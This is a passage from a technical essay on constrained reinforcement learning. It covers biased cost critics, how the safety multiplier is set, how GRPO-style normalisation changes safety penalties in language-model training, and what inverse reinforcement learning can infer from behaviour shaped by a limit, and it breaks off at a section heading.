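In a safe agent, the two biases reinforce each other. In the small example with λ = 3, the risky action adds 2 to the reward value and 1 to the cost value, so its score relative to the safe action is 2 − 3 = −1. Suppose the critics' estimates are accurate for the safe action, but for the risky action they are off by 0.8 for reward and 0.3 for cost, each equally likely to be too high or too low. If only the reward estimate is wrong, the risky action's score is at most 2.8 − 3 = −0.2. If only the cost estimate is wrong, the score is at most 2 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.1. Either way, the agent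 still chooses the safe action. But if the reward estimate is too high and the cost estimate is too low, the score is 2.8 − 2.1 = 0.7, and the agent chooses the risky action.

The agent takes the risky action in one case out of four, and only when both errors make that action look better than it is. In the other three cases, it stays with the safe action.

### Underestimation in trained agents

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) identifies underestimated cost as a major problem for off-policy methods, which reuse data from older policies. These methods need less new data, but the critic often has to estimate values for actions that the older policies rarely took. To measure the error, the researchers ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the discounted cost with the critic's prediction. In two example tasks, the critic of a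 standard off-policy agent with a multiplier severely underestimated the cost, and the agent often broke the limit.

Their remedy is to train several cost critics from different starting weights and use an upper confidence bound:

cost estimate = average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

If four critics predict 4, 5, 5 and 6, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. With k = 0.5, the setting the researchers used in most tasks, the estimate is the average plus half the standard deviation, or 5.35. To keep the policy from swinging around the limit, they also penalize the squared violation, much as ALaM does. The agent then collects more data near its current policy, so the critics' predictions move closer together and the amount added to the average shrinks.

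Without the confidence bound (k = 0), the agent broke the limit much more often, and it never learned to comply in two tasks where a robot presses buttons among obstacles. Setting k too high reduced the reward. The researchers also tried the method on an advertising platform that updated its bidding policy only once a week. In the last two weeks of a four-week trial, the method brought in more than twice the payments of any of the four other methods. It missed advertisers' targets about 17% to 18% of the time, compared with 20% to 23% for the others.

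Agents that learn only from fresh data can also underestimate cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods, including the PID rule, by comparing the critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low across several tasks. The paper plots this gap during training but doesn't report its average size.

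The method, MICE, adds an artificial cost near places where the agent has recently been unsafe. It stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited and compares each new state with the ten nearest. The similarity to a stored state at distance l is 0.001/(l² + 0.001), which is 1 for an identical state and about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. The artificial cost is the square root of the sum of the ten similarities, which the method then rescales. The critic learns from the real cost plus β times this artificial cost. β increases when the critic's predictions are below the measured costs and decreases when they are above.

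Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, six random seeds and 10 million training steps. MICE broke the limit much less than the comparison methods and earned similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its cost critic's error also approached zero. Taking the higher of two cost critics, the reverse of what TD3 does with reward critics, reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it.

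The researchers also replaced the artificial cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and the agent broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. So it matters where the extra cost is added, and adding more everywhere doesn't reliably make the agent safer. The formula for β contains a factor that shrinks towards zero during training. This keeps the artificial cost from distorting the final estimates, but it also prevents MICE from correcting an underestimate that appears late in training.

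Selection may not be the only cause of the bias in these experiments. A new critic usually predicts values close to zero, so it underestimates any substantial cost until it has seen enough data. Wu and colleagues found that even their cautious estimate didn't overestimate the cost early on in one button task, because costs were rare there. To separate the causes, researchers could compare the critic's error on the actions the policy prefers with its error on randomly chosen actions in the same states. Selection would make the error more negative on the preferred actions.

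### When the agent can't collect new data

Offline agents learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, so they can't test an action whose cost looks suspiciously low. DRCORL, the method in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), uses the same kind of confidence bound as Wu and colleagues and also keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the recorded data. The paper compares DRCORL with six other methods on simulated robots with a speed limit. The table includes two of the six: BCQ-Lag, which uses a multiplier, and CPQ, which deliberately overestimates cost. A reward of 0 matches the worst recorded run and 1 matches the best. Costs, in brackets, are scaled so that the limit is 1.

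| Robot | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (8.40) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.71 (14.7) | 0.86 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker2D | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.74 (0.30) |

CPQ's results show that pessimism can leave an agent too cautious or not cautious enough. Its Ant robot incurred no cost but did worse than the worst recorded run, while its HalfCheetah robot went far over the limit. DRCORL stayed within the limit on all four robots, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that came from its cautious critic and how much from imitating recorded behaviour.

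Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, argue that raising cost estimates isn't enough, because a large overestimate of reward can still outweigh them. They generate examples of unsafe and unfamiliar actions, then train the critics to assign those actions a higher cost and a lower reward.

### When caution overstates the cost

In an earlier paper, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues trained a critic to overestimate danger so that they could bound the probability of a catastrophic failure at every stage of training. They also analysed how this caution slows the policy's improvement.

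The drawback is that the agent may avoid an action because its cost estimate is too high, and so never gather the data that would correct the estimate. Suppose two actions earn the same reward. The first has a cost of 5, which the agent has estimated accurately from experience. The second has a true cost of 4, and several critics predict 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With k = 0.5, the second action's estimate is 4.75, so the agent tries it, and the new data reduces the critics' disagreement. With k = 1, the estimate is 5.5, so the agent never tries the action and the estimate stays too high.

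When the agent underestimates an action's cost, by contrast, it takes the action more often and so collects the data needed to correct the estimate. Over a long training run, the agent therefore tends to correct its underestimates and keep its overestimates, especially for actions it has stopped taking.

How well a confidence bound works also depends on what the critics' disagreement measures. *CARE-VI* (2026) points out that disagreement can't reveal an error that all the critics share. If the true cost is 5 and every critic predicts 3, the standard deviation is 0 and the cautious estimate is still 3. *BCPPO* (2026) adds that disagreement doesn't prove an action is unsafe, since it may only mean the critics have seen little data. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest prediction in the group, so that one low estimate can't make an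 action look safe. However, one unusually high prediction can then rule out a harmless action.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) measured the cost critics' bias in navigation tasks with a limit of 10. Its own method's bias converged to zero, while the other off-policy methods were either too conservative or unstable. Underestimation is therefore common, but designers should expect other errors too.

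### Missing data in the states the agent avoids

One way to get the missing data is to explore optimistically. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the cost estimate when it chooses where to explore. In the example above, subtracting one standard deviation lowers the second action's estimate to 2.5, so the agent tries it. But the same rule would make the agent try an unfamiliar action that really was dangerous.

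*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) limits this risk by giving the agent a known safe policy to fall back on. The agent explores until its cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the safe policy's remaining cost, would exceed the budget. If the budget were 25, the cost so far 15 and the forecast 12, the agent would have to switch to the safe policy. As the agent learns more about the environment, the forecast becomes less pessimistic. If the forecast fell to 8, the agent could explore for longer.

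Estimates for states the agent avoids can also become inaccurate. A lookup table keeps an old estimate until the agent returns to that state. In a neural network, training on the states the agent still visits can change the estimate, just as it can erase the penalty near a hazard in a network of multipliers. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) explains that an agent can forget that a state is dangerous, return to it and have to learn the danger again. The paper proposes keeping a permanent store of dangerous states and training a separate danger predictor on it. MICE's memory offers less protection against this forgetting because it holds only what the previous policy encountered.

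*Trial without Error* (2017) found evidence of such forgetting in the video game Pong. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers blocked catastrophic actions, the agent kept attempting them, and the rate of attempts fell only when the researchers stopped the agent's learning. Making the agent's choices deterministic didn't help, so randomness wasn't the cause. These results concern the policy network, but a cost critic trained on the same kind of data could forget in the same way.

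An estimate can also become inaccurate when the environment changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that agents trained with cost limits, including two that used multipliers, incurred less cost than ordinary agents but forgot more. A method that also protected older learning balanced safety and forgetting better but earned less reward.

### Setting the multiplier from the critic

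A cost error that is the same for every action cancels out when the agent compares actions. But the error matters in algorithms that also update λ by comparing the critic's estimate, instead of J_c, with a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues note that reward estimates don't have this problem, since they only need to rank the actions correctly.

In the small example with γ = 0.9, the limit on the discounted cost is 7.5. Suppose the agent takes the risky action 80% of the time, for a true cost of 8, but the critic predicts 7. The update rule then lowers λ when it should raise it. If the estimate stays 1 too low, λ stops changing only when the estimate reaches 7.5 and the true cost is 8.5. A constant error therefore has the same effect as changing the limit. The table shows where the agent ends up with an entropy bonus of τ = 1.

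| Critic's estimate | True discounted cost | Share of risky actions | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 too low | 8.5 | 85% | 0.27 |
| Correct | 7.5 | 75% | 0.90 |
| 1 too high | 6.5 | 65% | 1.38 |

In the first row, λ has the correct value for an 85% limit that the designer never set. In practice, the error also changes during training. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how inaccurate cost estimates can make λ fluctuate or drift, leaving the penalty too weak to keep the agent away from actions with high reward and high cost.

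Even with an accurate cost critic, an update can be wrong if the algorithm averages the critic's predictions over the wrong states. Off-policy methods often average over stored states from all parts of past episodes, but the limit applies to the expected cost from the start of an episode. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps with an average cost of 0.75 per step and no discounting. The expected cost from the first state is 75, but the average over all 100 states is only about 38 because later states have fewer steps left.

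*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) uses measured costs to correct the critic's average error. If the critic predicts an average cost of 7 and recent episodes average 8.5, the method adds 1.5 to every estimate. It applies this correction in a separate step that steers the policy towards safer actions. Liu and colleagues call the correction a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time. It also relies on the error being about the same everywhere, so it can't fix an error concentrated near a particular hazard.

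### Setting the multiplier from measured cost

The alternative is to update λ from the cost the agent actually incurs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) does this because a biased critic would otherwise distort both the policy and λ. *SafeDreamer* (2023) also updates λ from episode costs, and reports that critic errors hurt multiplier methods particularly when the cost limit is low.

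When λ is updated from measured costs, it keeps rising until the agent actually meets the cost limit, provided that the critic assigns higher costs to riskier actions. But the policy still learns from the critic, so λ has to compensate for the critic's errors. Suppose the critic estimates that the risky action adds 0.5 to the cost when it actually adds 1. With τ = 1, the agent still reaches the right mix of 75% risky actions, but λ has to rise to 1.80, twice the shadow price of 0.90. If the critic gave both actions the same cost, λ would rise without limit and never change the agent's choice.

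A single multiplier also can't correct errors that vary between states. Suppose the delivery robot's two halls each have a true cost of 2, but the critic estimates 2 for one and 1 for the other. The penalty for the first hall is then twice the penalty for the second, whatever λ is. The robot may meet its overall limit by giving up valuable deliveries through the first hall while still having too many collisions in the second.

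The PID rule that Gao and colleagues tested sets λ from measured costs, but its critic still underestimated cost and the agent exceeded the limit in one of the running tasks. Measured costs also contain no information about hazards the agent avoids. When the agent stays away from hazards, the measured cost falls below the limit and λ decreases. If the critic's cost estimate for a hazard has meanwhile become too low, the agent may return to it, and λ rises again only after the agent has incurred the cost.

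## Does normalising the training signal change the trade-off the designer set?

Many language model developers train without a critic to avoid its errors. They have the model write several answers to the same question, compare the answers' scores, and rescale the scores to a standard size. If the scores include a safety penalty, this rescaling can change how strongly the penalty affects training, even if the penalty's multiplier stays the same.

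### Training without a critic

For a language model, the state is the question plus the text written so far, and the action is the next piece of text. The critic is typically another network of about the same size as the model, which takes a lot of memory and computing power. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to do without it. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a scorer gives each answer a reward r. The advantage of an answer is

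A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every piece of text in the answer gets the same advantage. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 100, 100, 0 and 0 would give exactly the same advantages.

The division has a side effect even with a single reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that it gives more weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because their rewards vary little. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the group's standard deviation as a dial that controls which questions the model learns from and how strongly. With a reward and a cost, the standard deviation also controls how much the cost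 matters.

### Why the same multiplier acts differently in different groups

The simplest way to add a safety penalty is to compute S = r − λc for each answer and then normalise S. Let σ_r, σ_c and σ_S be the standard deviations of the reward, the cost and the mixture within a group. The advantage is then

A = (σ_r/σ_S) z_r − (λσ_c/σ_S) z_c

where z_r and z_c are the reward and the cost, each normalised on its own. The two brackets are the effective weights. Each is the component's multiplier (1 for the reward) times its own spread, divided by the spread of the mixture.

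Suppose four answers have rewards of 10, 10, 0 and 0, and costs of 2, 0, 2 and 0. The standard deviation is 5 for reward and 1 for cost, and the two are uncorrelated. With λ = 1, the mixture has a standard deviation of √(25 + 1), or about 5.1, so the effective weights are 0.98 for reward and 0.20 for cost. Two answers with the same reward but costs of 0 and 2 have advantages that differ by 0.39.

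On another question, all four answers earn a reward of 10 and the costs are again 2, 0, 2 and 0. The rewards are all equal, so the mixture's standard deviation is λ, and dividing by it cancels λ. For any positive λ, the answers with a cost of 2 get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. The table shows how much a cost of 2 lowers an answer's advantage.

| λ | No division | Reward varies | Reward is the same for all |
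|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.39 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.79 | 2 |

At λ = 0.01, GRPO penalises the same unsafe behaviour 500 times as strongly when the rewards are equal as when they vary.

The low effective weight of 0.20 does not by itself distort the trade-off. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) notes that dividing a whole group by one number preserves the relative weights of its rewards. In the first group, a reward difference of 10 becomes 1.96 and a cost difference of 2 becomes 0.39, so the ratio is still 5 to 1, as λ = 1 requires. The trade-off changes when the algorithm adds up groups that it has divided by different numbers.

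In the small example, normalisation makes the multiplier λ determine only which action training favours, not how strongly. If half the samples in a group are risky and half are safe, the risky ones have a penalised reward of 2 − λ and the safe ones have 0. After normalisation, the risky action gets +1 for any λ below 2 and −1 for any λ above it. Training therefore favours the risky action as strongly at λ = 1.9 as it does with no penalty, and disfavours it just as strongly once λ passes 2.

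Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive how a group's policy update responds to a small change in a multiplier. Let D be the update before the division, and N_c the direction in which the policy would have to move to increase the cost. The response is

−N_c/σ_S + D × Cov(S, c)/σ_S³

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against the cost. The second term arises because λ also changes the denominator, which rescales the whole update, including the parts for the reward and any other constraints. In the group with varying rewards, raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the reward's effective weight from 0.98 to 0.45. The full theorem adds a second kind of coupling. The method's weights on reward and costs always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

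### Normalising each part first

Constrained GRPO, the method Girgis and colleagues propose, normalises the reward and each cost separately before applying the weights. With one cost and a weight of 1 on the reward, the advantage is z_r − λz_c. In both groups above, a cost of 2 now lowers an answer's advantage by 2λ, so the multiplier has the same effect in each.

The first comparison of the two orders used a ten-by-ten grid in which an agent has to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares are lava, which carries a penalty, and the agent is also penalised if its battery runs low. With fixed weights and the combined signal normalised, a lava weight of just 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits. When each part was normalised first, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. Much of this difference probably arises because the agent earns a reward only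 at the goal. In many groups, either all eight runs earn it or none do, so their rewards are equal and the penalties alone determine the update.

The researchers then let the multipliers vary, with a limit of 1% on each cost. When they combined the signals before normalising, both costs fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the logged multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and much noisier than the multipliers, and the lava and goal weights swapped order at one point. When they normalised the signals separately, the agent used its cost allowance, and results varied less across the five seeds.

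The second test used a model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path from camera images. The reward covered progress and comfort, and the limits required at least 99% compliance with three rules: avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 for any scene with a serious violation. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car often starts in a bad position.

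| Training method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Fixed equal weights, combined first | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Fixed equal weights, normalised first | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Moving multipliers, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Moving multipliers, normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Moving multipliers, PPO with a critic | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Normalising each part first did better in every matched pair. But PPO with a learned critic did best in stage 2 and avoided at-fault collisions more often in both stages (98.6% against 95.7% in stage 1), though it made less progress along the route. So the results support normalising first if you use GRPO, but they don't show that GRPO is better than PPO for a safety limit.

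The third test used grade-school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the limits required correct answers, a set format and whole-number results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test problems for three model sizes.

| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required in training | 75 | 90 | 95 |
| PPO with a critic | 60.4 | 64.2 | 89.1 |
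| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0 | 75.1 | 73.1 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 71.2 | 80.2 | 88.7 |

At the largest size, PPO was slightly more accurate, but its answers averaged 328 tokens (pieces of text) against 257. Combining first gave answers of only 120 tokens at that size, but they were much less accurate. All the models met their required rate of correct answers on the training problems but missed it on the test problems.

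### The remedy also changes the objective

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalising each part first doesn't exactly preserve the original objective either. In the group with varying rewards, suppose one answer has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward and cost of 0. At λ = 1, the original objective scores the first answer 8 and the second 0. After separate normalisation, both have an advantage of 0. The reward varies five times as much as the cost, so putting both on the same scale makes each unit of cost count five times as much relative to reward.

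In the small example, the reward always varies twice as much as the cost, so normalising moves the threshold from λ = 2 to λ = 1. A designer who chose λ = 1.5 as a fair exchange rate would want the agent to take the risky action, but the agent would avoid it.

The trade-off can also drift as behaviour improves. Suppose a group has 16 answers, and each unsafe answer has a raw penalty of 1. If eight are unsafe, the penalty's standard deviation is 0.5, and being unsafe lowers an answer's advantage by 2λ. If only one is unsafe, the standard deviation is 0.24, and being unsafe lowers the advantage by 4.1λ. The effective penalty per violation therefore grows as violations become rarer instead of staying fixed, which some designers may welcome.

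The problem is less serious when the multiplier λ is updated during training, because λ can adjust until the measured cost meets the limit, whatever the units. If the designer fixes λ as a considered judgement, it can't correct for the units this way.

### Other ways to set the scale

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed normalising each reward separately before adding them, so that the one with the largest spread doesn't dominate. They prove that this gives each reward the same correlation with the advantage if the rewards are uncorrelated. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98 under ordinary GRPO, and 0.71 each under MO-GRPO.

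In another experiment, models were trained to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, one model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and in some cases stopped writing Japanese altogether. An AI judge preferred its translations to the original model's 36% of the time, compared with 69% for the same model trained with MO-GRPO. Giving each reward equal influence is a reasonable default when the rewards' scales are arbitrary, but it is still a choice of trade-off. A designer who considers one goal more important has to add weights again.

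*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies such weights after normalising each reward, then normalises the total across the whole batch of questions. That last step divides every group by the same number, so it keeps the balance between groups. The paper's main concern is information lost in ordinary GRPO. With two answers, GRPO gives the same advantages whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the answer that scored 2 may have achieved two goals.

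The experiments also show that the weights a designer sets can have little effect even after this correction. A model learned to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, and keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of answers to hard competition problems that were too long. That share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on those problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

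Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, worked badly in another test, where a model learning to use software tools earned between −3 and 3 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. Without the division, the model never produced the right format on the test set, compared with 76% of the time under ordinary GRPO and 81% under GDPO. The correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward. Ordinary GRPO gives the format reward its full strength whenever the answers tie on correctness, so the distortion caused by the division may have helped here.

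CorrGRPO keeps the designer's exchange rate within each group and changes only the denominator, which it computes from the correlations between the components. A correlation doesn't depend on units, so λ no longer cancels. In the two example groups, the denominators are √2 and 1, so a cost of 2 lowers the advantage by 1.41λ in the first and 2λ in the second. Hu and colleagues report gains over ordinary GRPO in coding, tool use and agent security, but they used fixed weights, so how the method works with a changing multiplier is still unknown.

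*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead measures each reward's mean and spread once, before training, and keeps them fixed. This stops the exchange rate from drifting, although dividing by each group's spread afterwards would bring back the equal-reward problem. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) prevents secondary rewards from overturning the preference set by the main one. If the main reward is helpfulness, a safety penalty could not override a preference for the more helpful response, so a designer would have to make safety the main reward.

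### Safety training for language models

The constrained approach was applied to language models before GRPO was. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They trained the language model with PPO and a moving multiplier. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also added new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

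They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in the first round. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the moving multiplier.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images, and keeps separate advantages for reward and cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates text. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, normalises reward and cost separately, as Constrained GRPO does.

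In the most direct test of normalisation in this setting, *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small model that reads images and text, with limits of 10% each on helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. For harmful requests, the reward was already 1 minus the estimated probability of harm. Adding the penalty gives 1 − (1 + λ) × harm, and dividing by the group's spread cancels the factor 1 + λ. This is the equal-reward case again, since the answers differ only in harm. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on about 1,000 adversarial prompts, averaged over three seeds.

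| Treatment of the signal | No limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Combined first, then normalised | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| No division | 13.1 | 6.1 |
| Each part normalised first | 8.9 | 4.8 |

With the usual order, the multiplier for harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model became no safer. Leaving out the division worked here, unlike in the tool-use test, perhaps because all of Han's scores lay between 0 and 1. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch had little effect. In a single seed, harm was 8.3% without limits and 7.5% with them.

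These results with limits depended on a second correction. The scoring model estimated an 18% chance of refusal on harmless requests when the true rate was 2%. Because this estimate was above the 10% limit, the multiplier for refusals rose to between 1.5 and 3.0, which penalised refusals that were already rare and worked against the harm limit. With each part normalised first, harm fell from 7.6% to 4.8% after Han corrected the scores.

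### Reading a logged multiplier

Training software usually records the multiplier at each step. This record directly reflects the history of the measured cost, which is all the update rule uses, so it doesn't necessarily show how strong the safety penalty is. Han's multiplier for refusals rose because of a faulty measurement, and the multiplier for harm rose while the penalty stayed the same. In the driving test with combined signals, the weight on staying within the drivable area came close to its maximum of 1, but compliance never reached 99% and the car's progress stayed high.

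To recover the actual trade-off, you need to know whether the software combined the signals before or after normalising them, and the spread of each component. If it combined them first, λ is the exchange rate within each group, but the penalty's strength in that group is λσ_c/σ_S. If it normalised each one first, the exchange rate in the original units is λσ_r/σ_c. In the small example, a logged λ of 1 therefore means that one unit of cost offsets two units of reward. If the weights add up to 1, as in Constrained GRPO, λ in this formula is the cost's weight divided by the reward's. Without this conversion, the logged number doesn't measure how much reward the agent would gain if the limit were loosened, and comparing it between runs with different rewards or different normalisation is meaningless.

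Even a correctly converted multiplier may not work as a fixed penalty. In one of Han's runs without the division, the multiplier for harm peaked at 2.0 and settled at 1.42, and 7.6% of answers were harmful. Training again with the multiplier fixed at 1.42 gave 12.0% harmful answers, about the same as with no penalty. Fixing it at 2, with a small penalty on refusals, gave 8.1%. Each figure comes from a single run. The runs lasted only 80 updates, so the multiplier's earlier, higher values had probably shaped the policy before it settled.

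## Can an agent's preferences be read from its behaviour after penalised training?

A logged multiplier is hard to interpret even for the people who ran the training, and an outside observer usually has no log and can only watch what the agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's actions. But if a safety limit or penalty has shaped those actions, many different rewards explain them equally well.

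### What behaviour reveals when there is no limit

To infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, an observer first has to assume how a reward leads to actions. Skalse and Abate list the three usual assumptions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023): the agent always acts optimally, it chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's optimal value, or it maximises reward plus an entropy bonus.

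Under the first assumption, an observer can learn very little from behaviour. If an agent in the small example always takes the risky action, the observer learns only that the risky action's reward is at least as high as the safe action's. A reward gap of 0.01 would produce the same behaviour as a gap of 2.

An entropy bonus makes the size of the gap visible. With τ = 1 and no limit, the agent takes the risky action 88% of the time. The observer can undo the calculation:

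reward gap = τ ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

The same idea works in larger tasks, up to a point. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy chooses each action with probability π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ), where Q and V include the future entropy bonus. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

τ ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

with V(s′) averaged over the possible next states. The right-hand side is the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term whose potential is V. An observer who treats the log-probabilities as rewards therefore recovers a shaped version of the true reward, which has the same best policy.

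Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that shaping is the only ambiguity left in this setting if the reward depends on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues extended the analysis to rewards that also depend on the next state. The observer needs unlimited data and must know the temperature, the discount factor and how the environment responds to actions.

An agent's behaviour reveals less about its rewards under other bonuses for randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the entropy bonus in the small example with a penalty of half the sum of the squared action probabilities. The agent then takes the risky action every time, as it would for any reward gap of 1 or more.

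### What a binding limit hides

Suppose the agent has to keep to the 75% limit, still with τ = 1. An observer who doesn't know about the limit sees three risky actions for every safe one and infers a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. The true gap is 2, and the difference of about 0.90 is the limit's shadow price.

An observer who knows about the limit avoids this mistake but can only infer a range for the reward gap. The agent would take the risky action 75% of the time whether that action's reward were higher by 1.10, 2 or 100. The observer can rule out only gaps below 1.10, because the agent would then take the risky action less often than the limit allows.

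Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this. With an entropy bonus and one limit, a reward explains the agent's behaviour exactly when

r = τ ln π + shaping + ξc

for some potential-based shaping term and some number ξ. If the limit is slack, ξ has to be 0 and only the shaping is unknown. If the limit is binding, any ξ from 0 upwards fits. In the example, ξ = 0 gives a gap of 1.10, ξ = 0.90 gives 2 and ξ = 2.90 gives 4. Each further limit that binds adds another unknown number. Without the entropy bonus there is one more source of ambiguity, because the reward for any action the agent never takes could be lower by any amount.

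More data doesn't narrow this range. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also calculate how many recorded runs are enough to imitate an expert almost perfectly in the same task. About 23,300 runs of 42 steps are enough, with 95% probability, for a reward with 36 unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, features no larger than 1, γ = 0.9 and a shortfall of at most 0.1 per step. But the observer could imitate the expert perfectly and still not know whether the gap was 1.10 or 100.

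### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

This ambiguity matters only when the task or the limit changes, because until then every reward that fits the agent's behaviour makes the same predictions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the agent gets a suitable bonus for randomness, an observer must identify the reward up to a constant to predict behaviour under all possible limits and all small changes to the environment. If the task has more than one state, an observer who knows nothing about the reward beforehand can never identify it this precisely by watching the agent in a single environment.

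Shaping was harmless before but causes trouble here, because it cancels only in the environment where the observer inferred the reward. Suppose the delivery robot comes to a junction where turning left leads to the left hall and turning right leads to the right hall. The observer's inferred reward includes a potential of 10 for the left hall and 0 for everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, this adds 9 to the reward for turning left and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving the left hall. After discounting, these sum to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the shaping does not affect the robot's choice.

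Then builders change the corridor so that turning left also leads to the right hall, but by a longer route. The inferred reward still adds 9 for turning left, but the robot never enters the left hall and so never loses the 10. A robot trained on this reward would take the longer route even though the shorter one leads to the same hall.

The observer could attach the 9 to arriving in the left hall instead of to the turn itself. That fixes this error, but another problem follows from the work of Skalse and colleagues. Behaviour contains no information about the reward for moves that were impossible at the time. Turning left into the right hall was impossible before the building work, so any reward for that move fits the observations.

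Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their results on a grid of 36 cells. The expert earned 0.5 per step in two of the cells, received an entropy bonus, and could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas. The researchers inferred its reward in four ways, either including or ignoring these limits and allowing rewards either in any cell or only in the 20 edge cells. They then trained a new agent on each inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the expert on the true reward plus the entropy bonus.

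| How the reward was inferred | Shortfall per step, same limits | Shortfall per step, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Limits known, rewards only at the edge | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Limits known, rewards anywhere | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Limits ignored, rewards only at the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Limits ignored, rewards anywhere | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The last row shows the problem with judging an inferred reward by how well it reproduces behaviour. Because rewards were allowed in any cell, the inferred reward could include penalties for the restricted areas. The new agent did almost as well as the expert while the limits applied, and worst of all once the researchers lifted them. The researchers used the expert's exact behaviour instead of samples, so a lack of data can't explain the errors.

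### Two agents that behave alike

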